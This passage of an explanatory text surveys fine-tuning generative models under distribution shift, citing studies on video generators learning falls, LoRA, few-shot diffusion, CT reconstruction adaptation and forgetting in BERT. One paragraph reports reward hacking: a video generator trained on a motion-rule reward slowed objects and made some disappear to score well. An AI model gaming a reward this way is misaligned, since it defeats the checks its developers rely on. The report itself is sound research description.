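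Fine-tuning can also make the network worse at what it did well before, which researchers call forgetting. This is unavoidable in the simple model because it has only one estimate. After 36 stools with m = 5, that estimate is about 4.5, which is far too high for an ordinary chair. A network can do better if it learns to treat stools and chairs differently, but both tasks still share the same weights.

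However, much of what a network has learned may still apply. The old average limits the simple model's performance only when the shift is large. A chair generator has also learned about edges, wood grain and perspective, which are just as useful for stools.

In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such reusable features in a network that predicts airflow around wing sections. The network gives one answer for each shape and set of flight conditions, so it isn't a generator. They pretrained it on about 255,000 simulations of one family of wing shapes. On a second family, its predictions of lift were barely better than always predicting zero.

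They then froze all the pretrained weights and trained only a small added module on 1,000 simulations of the new family. The average error in lift was 0.041, compared with 0.054 for an identical network trained from scratch on the same simulations. Training only the module achieved 83% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. When they attached the same module to a network without pretraining, the error was 0.112, so the low error depended on the pretrained weights. This comparison used a single sample of training data, but it suggests that a network can fail almost completely on a new distribution and still contain most of the features it needs.

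### A video generator that learns to drop things

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning on one simple event, an object falling. A video generator is given a picture of an object in mid-air and has to show it fall. The researchers filmed 361 real falls as tests, each starting with the object hanging from an invisible wire. They tried eight generators available at the time, including Sora, Kling and Runway Gen 3. In many of the generated videos the object never moved, and in some it rose.

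They then fine-tuned an open generator, Open-Sora, on simulated videos of household objects falling to the ground or onto a small pile. The next table gives the average distance between the object's generated and true positions, and the overlap between its generated and true outlines, measured by the IoU score used earlier for 3D shapes.

| Generator | Real falls: position error | Real falls: overlap | Simulated falls, new objects: position error | Simulated falls, new objects: overlap |
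|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 0.174 | 0.065 | 0.140 | 0.031 |
| Kling 1.5 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.132 | 0.029 |
| CogVideoX | 0.138 | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Open-Sora, before fine-tuning | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| Open-Sora, after fine-tuning | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |

Fine-tuning Open-Sora on simulated falls more than halved its position error on real ones and put it well ahead of the commercial generators. Those generators all date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how current ones would perform. Even the best overlap between a generated object and its true outline was low, because an object that falls slightly early or late soon no longer overlaps that outline.

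The researchers fine-tuned on sets of 500 to 20,000 videos, always for 5,000 updates. The scores stopped improving at about 5,000 videos. Each update used 128 videos, so the model saw every video about 128 times in a set of 5,000 and about 1,280 times in a set of 500. Overfitting may therefore explain part of the weaker result with 500 videos, and a shorter run on that set might have scored better.

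Five thousand videos is a small set for a video generator, but it is far more than few-shot fine-tuning usually involves. The lamp study used about the same number.

Pretraining was essential, since the denoising network performed far worse than the fine-tuned model when the researchers trained it on the same 5,000 videos from random starting weights. Kang, Yue and colleagues had found that pretraining on internet videos did not help with plain moving balls, but household objects in realistic rooms have much more in common with those videos.

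### Falls from new heights and distances

The fine-tuning videos showed falls from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, at distances of 1 to 3 metres from the camera. Li and colleagues also tested heights of up to 2.5 metres and distances of up to 5 metres.

| Measure | Inside the fine-tuned range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| Overlap | 0.155 | 0.049 |
| Error in the time of the fall, in seconds | 0.091 | 0.187 |

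The drop in overlap exaggerates the failure, because distant objects look smaller, so a miss of the same size leaves less of the outlines overlapping. The timing error is better evidence, because it doubled even though the longest falls lasted only 29% longer (0.71 seconds from 2.5 metres, compared with 0.55 seconds from 1.5 metres).

It is less clear whether this is fallback on the falls used in fine-tuning. The height of the object in the picture, t seconds after its release, is

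y(t) = (f / Z) · (Y₀ − ½gt²)

where Y₀ is the starting height, Z the distance from the camera, g the acceleration of gravity and f a constant of the lens. A small object nearby can look exactly like a large one far away, so a single picture may not settle Z. Placing the object at a familiar distance would then be a legitimate guess. If the model did this with high, distant objects, they would fall too quickly, but the study reports only the size of the timing errors and not their direction.

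A picture that is compatible with many distances is also compatible with many fall times, so a more demanding test is whether the model generates each fall time in the right proportion. The researchers fine-tuned the model on new simulations with a much wider spread of fall times, then generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures. Individual falls were consistent with some physically possible distance and height, but for all 50 pictures, the distribution of fall times differed significantly from the correct one. With samples of this size, that means the two cumulative distributions were at least about 13 percentage points apart somewhere.

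### Rewards for constant acceleration

Training on more than about 5,000 of the same kind of video did not help further, so Li and colleagues added a second stage. The model generated a video of a fall, a program scored how closely it matched the simulated video of that fall, and training adjusted the weights to raise the score. When the score compared motion or depth, the position error on real falls decreased from 0.076 to 0.067. Scoring this way requires the correct video for every training case.

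Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, instead rewarded agreement with a law of motion. They first fine-tuned Open-Sora on 50,000 simulated videos of objects falling, flying after a throw, or sliding up or down a ramp. In all of these motions the acceleration is constant. If φ_t is the distance an object moves between frame t and the next, constant acceleration means

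φ_{t+1} − 2φ_t + φ_{t−1} = 0

An object that moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels passes, since 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. One that moves 2, 4 and then 4 pixels fails, since 4 − 8 + 2 = −2, and the model receives a penalty. Such rewards are called verifiable because a program can check the rule on any generated video.

The rule doesn't fix the strength of gravity, because movements of 1, 2 and 3 pixels pass too. A motionless object or an empty scene also passes. Le and colleagues therefore added a second term, which compares visual features of the generated video with those of the simulated one. They describe it as conserving mass, but in practice it keeps the object's appearance the same.

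The table shows average errors before and after this stage. The tests outside the fine-tuned range included higher releases, steeper throws and ramps, faster slides and altered friction.

| Error | In range, before | In range, after | Out of range, before | Out of range, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.110 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.121 |
| Velocity | 0.279 | 0.263 | 0.423 | 0.382 |
| Acceleration | 3.32 | 3.04 | 6.15 | 5.16 |

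The rewards reduced every error, including in conditions absent from the model's training data. In those unfamiliar conditions, they recovered 29% of the loss in velocity accuracy and 35% of the loss in acceleration accuracy, relative to the model's performance in familiar conditions before the rewards. The gap in position error between familiar and unfamiliar conditions grew slightly, from 0.020 to 0.024, because the rewards helped more in familiar ones. Le and colleagues also report gains on the 361 real falls from the PISA experiments.

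Training without the appearance term led to reward hacking, in which the score improves but the behaviour it was meant to encourage does not. The average speed in the model's ramp videos dropped by two thirds, and some objects disappeared. This version had the lowest acceleration error of all the methods tested, 2.53, so a low error is weak evidence of correct motion. With both terms, the average speed still fell by 30%. The study doesn't give the speed in the true videos, so it is unclear whether this drop was a correction or a milder form of the same problem.

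### Learning from a few images

A hospital with a new scanner or a company with a new product may have only a handful of examples to fine-tune on. According to *Uni-DAD* (2025), a study of image generation from small datasets, training on so few images easily leads to overfitting.

A common precaution is to limit how far the weights can move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

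W_new = W + BCᵀ

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning changes a million weights, while LoRA trains only 8,000 if B and C have four columns each. But *Uni-DAD* notes that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when the shift is stronger. The simple model has the same trade-off, since a small t² makes the estimate less sensitive to chance variation but slows its move toward a distant average.

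*Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) used CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, to compare full fine-tuning on 1, 5 and 20 images from new classes with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and uses no images from those classes, only information from related ones. Every fine-tuning run had 100 updates, so the runs differed only in the number of images. With 1 or 5 images, the fine-tuned model's outputs matched the real images less well than the other method's outputs did. With 20, the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance.

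Another approach is to train a diffusion model on small patches of images instead of whole ones. A picture 256 pixels wide and high contains 37,249 overlapping patches of 64 by 64 pixels. These patches are far from independent, but even a few pictures can teach the model a good deal about local texture. The model also learns less about how distant parts of a picture go together, so it has a weaker whole-image prior to fall back on. *When the Prior Is Wrong* (Wang and Bouman, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which patch-based models did better on unfamiliar measurements, much as networks trained on patches did better with unfamiliar 3D shapes.

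Patches correct only one kind of mistake, though. If the new images differ from the old ones in fine texture, a patch model has learned the wrong texture too. Patch size controls how much of the original prior remains, and Wang and Bouman point out that existing methods don't determine the right size from the measurement.

### Adapting to a single measurement

In medical imaging, there may be no clean example of the new kind of image, only the measurement from which the hospital wants to reconstruct one. In *Steerable Conditional Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Medical Image Reconstruction*, Barbano, Denker and colleagues (2023) fine-tune the diffusion model on that one measurement while the model produces the image.

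At each denoising step, the program adjusts a small set of added LoRA weights Δθ so that the network's predicted image fits the measurement y better. The adjustment reduces

½‖A x̂(Δθ) − y‖²

where A again turns an image into measurements, and x̂(Δθ) is the predicted image after a correction toward y. After a few such adjustments, the solver carries out the denoising step with the new prediction and moves on. The original weights stay as they were, so the next patient's scan can start from the original model.

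Changing the weights can do more than correcting the image alone, because the network applies the same small filters across the whole image. This also means that one image can supply many examples of a local pattern. If the measurement shows in one region that the image has no ellipses, the adjusted filters may stop producing them elsewhere.

Barbano and colleagues tested this on simulated CT scans with 60 angles. For three of their combinations, they also tested a model trained on the right kind of image, so recovery can be calculated. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. The "matched" and "mismatched" columns come from the same solver without adaptation.

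| Training images | Test images | Matched model | Mismatched model | Mismatched, adapted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ellipses | Abdominal CT | 39.55 | 30.82 | 33.98 | 36% |
| Simulated brain images | Abdominal CT | 39.55 | 29.83 | 34.58 | 49% |
| Abdominal CT | Synthetic ellipses | 36.91 | 33.11 | 35.41 | 61% |

Adaptation always helped, but on the abdominal scans it recovered less than half of the lost performance, and the remaining squared error was more than three times that of the matched model. The model trained on brain images started worst on the abdominal scans but regained more than the one trained on ellipses, so a larger initial loss did not mean lower recovery. Three combinations are too few to establish a pattern, and the ellipses are also a different and simpler target.

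On a real scan of a walnut, a model trained on ellipses drew small ellipses inside the nut. Adaptation removed them but also smoothed away some fine detail. It kept its advantage when the researchers reduced the number of angles from 120 to 30, but they expect it to fail if the measurement contains too little information, because the measurement is its only source of new evidence.

Adaptation can slightly reduce image quality when the test images are similar to the training images. For a model trained and tested on ellipses, it lowered the score from 36.91 to 36.02 decibels. It also takes about 48 seconds per image, compared with 6 for the ordinary solver.

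In *Deep Diffusion Image Prior for Efficient OOD Adaptation in 3D Inverse Problems*, Chung and Ye (2024) generalized the method and extended it to 3D reconstruction. They report that a model trained only on artificial test images could solve several 3D tasks with very different objects. *PET Image Reconstruction Using Deep Diffusion Image Prior* (2025) applies the approach to positron emission tomography, which maps a radioactive tracer in the body.

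### What a measurement cannot correct

Suppose the measurement covers a bar stool's seat but not its backrest. Adapting the weights to fit the high seat will probably change the predicted backrest too, but without a backrest measurement, that change could be in the wrong direction. In ordinary chairs, high seats go with high backs, so the adapted model might well predict an even higher backrest, although the stool's actual backrest is low.

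Wang and Bouman make the related criticism that the network's architecture largely determines how such methods change the unmeasured parts, and that the adapted network may no longer represent any consistent prior. The methods also need careful tuning to avoid overfitting to noise, and they work best when the measurement clearly conflicts with the prior.

Their alternative starts from a specific suspicion about what is wrong. The user chooses a way of altering the training images, with a strength a between 0 (no change) and 1. A diffusion model learns the images at every strength, and the program then calculates how well each strength explains the new measurement:

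p(a | y) ∝ p(a) · p(y | a)

The result estimates how far off the original prior was in that one respect. It is useful only if the measurement can detect the suspected error. If the company suspects that the learned link between seats and backrests is wrong but measures only seats, the result is inconclusive because the measurement is equally consistent with any strength of that link.

Wang and Bouman applied this to telescope observations of the black hole M87*, using a prior learned from physical simulations. They tested whether the ring of light was more elliptical than in the simulations, and whether there was an extra compact source of light. The observations could not settle whether the ring was more elliptical, because the telescopes are only weakly sensitive to that change. Data from two of the four observation days in 2017 favoured a stronger extra source than most simulated cases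 did, and the extra light appeared southwest of the ring on all four days. It might come from material in a jet, but a different flaw in the simulations could also explain it. There is no true image to check the answer against, as is usual when a scientific prior is in doubt.

### Recovery at different degrees of shift

The two studies of falling and thrown objects each compared one set of conditions inside the fine-tuned range with one set outside it. Two points aren't enough to tell whether errors grow steadily with distance from the range or jump at its edge, or to test the simple model's prediction that more severe shifts require more examples.

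Pochinapeddi and colleagues varied the amount of new data under two shifts. In the milder one, only the family of wing shapes changed. In the larger one, the simulations also included the point where smooth airflow turns turbulent, which the pretraining simulations had left out. After fine-tuning on 1,000 simulations, the network's average error in lift was 0.038 for the milder shift and 0.046 for the larger one. A network trained from scratch needed about 3,250 simulations to match it under the milder shift and 2,580 under the larger one.

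With 5,000 simulations the order reversed, and pretraining was equivalent to having 1.56 times as much data under the milder shift and 1.86 times as much under the larger one. This may have been because the network trained from scratch had nearly matched the pretrained one on the easier problem but still had more to learn about the harder one. The benefit of pretraining therefore depended on both the amount of new data and the size of the shift.

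Fine-tuning also worked better when the examples covered more wing shapes. The main runs used a few shapes, each under many flight conditions. Spreading the same 1,000 simulations over many shapes, with about one condition each, reduced the error under both shifts. The saving from pretraining rose from 3.3 to 4.0 times under the milder shift but hardly changed under the larger one. Pretraining had already covered the flight conditions, so adding shapes helped more than adding conditions. Neither set of examples could make up for physics missing from the pretraining data.

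### Forgetting and shift severity

In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied severity over many levels, but measured how fine-tuning affected performance on the original task instead of recovery on the new one. They defined forgetting as the loss on the original task after fine-tuning minus the loss before it. A negative value means fine-tuning on unfamiliar data improved performance on familiar data.

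Their theory concerns a transformer with one layer that learns from examples in its prompt. To answer a question about an input, it has to pay attention to earlier examples with the same input and ignore the others. Let α be the strength of a correct match and β the strength of a wrong one. Fine-tuning on shifted inputs then changes the strengths for the original inputs as follows:

new α_k = α_k + γ_k² Δ
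new β_nk = β_nk − γ_k γ_n Λ

For the shifted inputs, fine-tuning strengthened correct matches by Δ and weakened wrong ones by Λ. γ_k measures the similarity between original input k and its shifted version, from 1 (identical) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (reversed). Because γ_k² can't be negative, strengthening correct matches for the shifted inputs never hurts the original task. But if one input stays the same and another is reversed, γ_k γ_n is negative, and weakening a wrong match for the shifted inputs strengthens it for the original ones.

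In a simulation with two inputs, the researchers left one unchanged and varied γ for the other. Fine-tuning improved performance on the original task when γ was positive or slightly negative, and reduced it when γ was close to −1.

They then trained BERT, an older language model that classifies text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from fiction. They fine-tuned it on pairs from other sources, sorted into groups by their similarity to the fiction. Forgetting increased steadily as similarity fell for government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles, but stayed about the same for travel writing. Less similar groups also caused more forgetting when the pairs came from a separate, more distant dataset.

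In another BERT experiment, researchers created the shift by rotating part of the network's internal representation, and forgetting did not steadily increase with the angle. It was lowest at about 90 degrees and clearly positive near 180 degrees. Changes at right angles to the original features may leave those features mostly intact, so a shift that is large by one measure can still cause little forgetting.

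Deng and colleagues suggest choosing or weighting fine-tuning examples by their similarity to the original data. They do not test this, and examples that protect the original task may be the least useful for learning the new one. If a furniture company fine-tuned its generator only on its most chair-like stools, the generator would probably still draw chairs accurately, but it might never learn to draw a tall stool with a low back.
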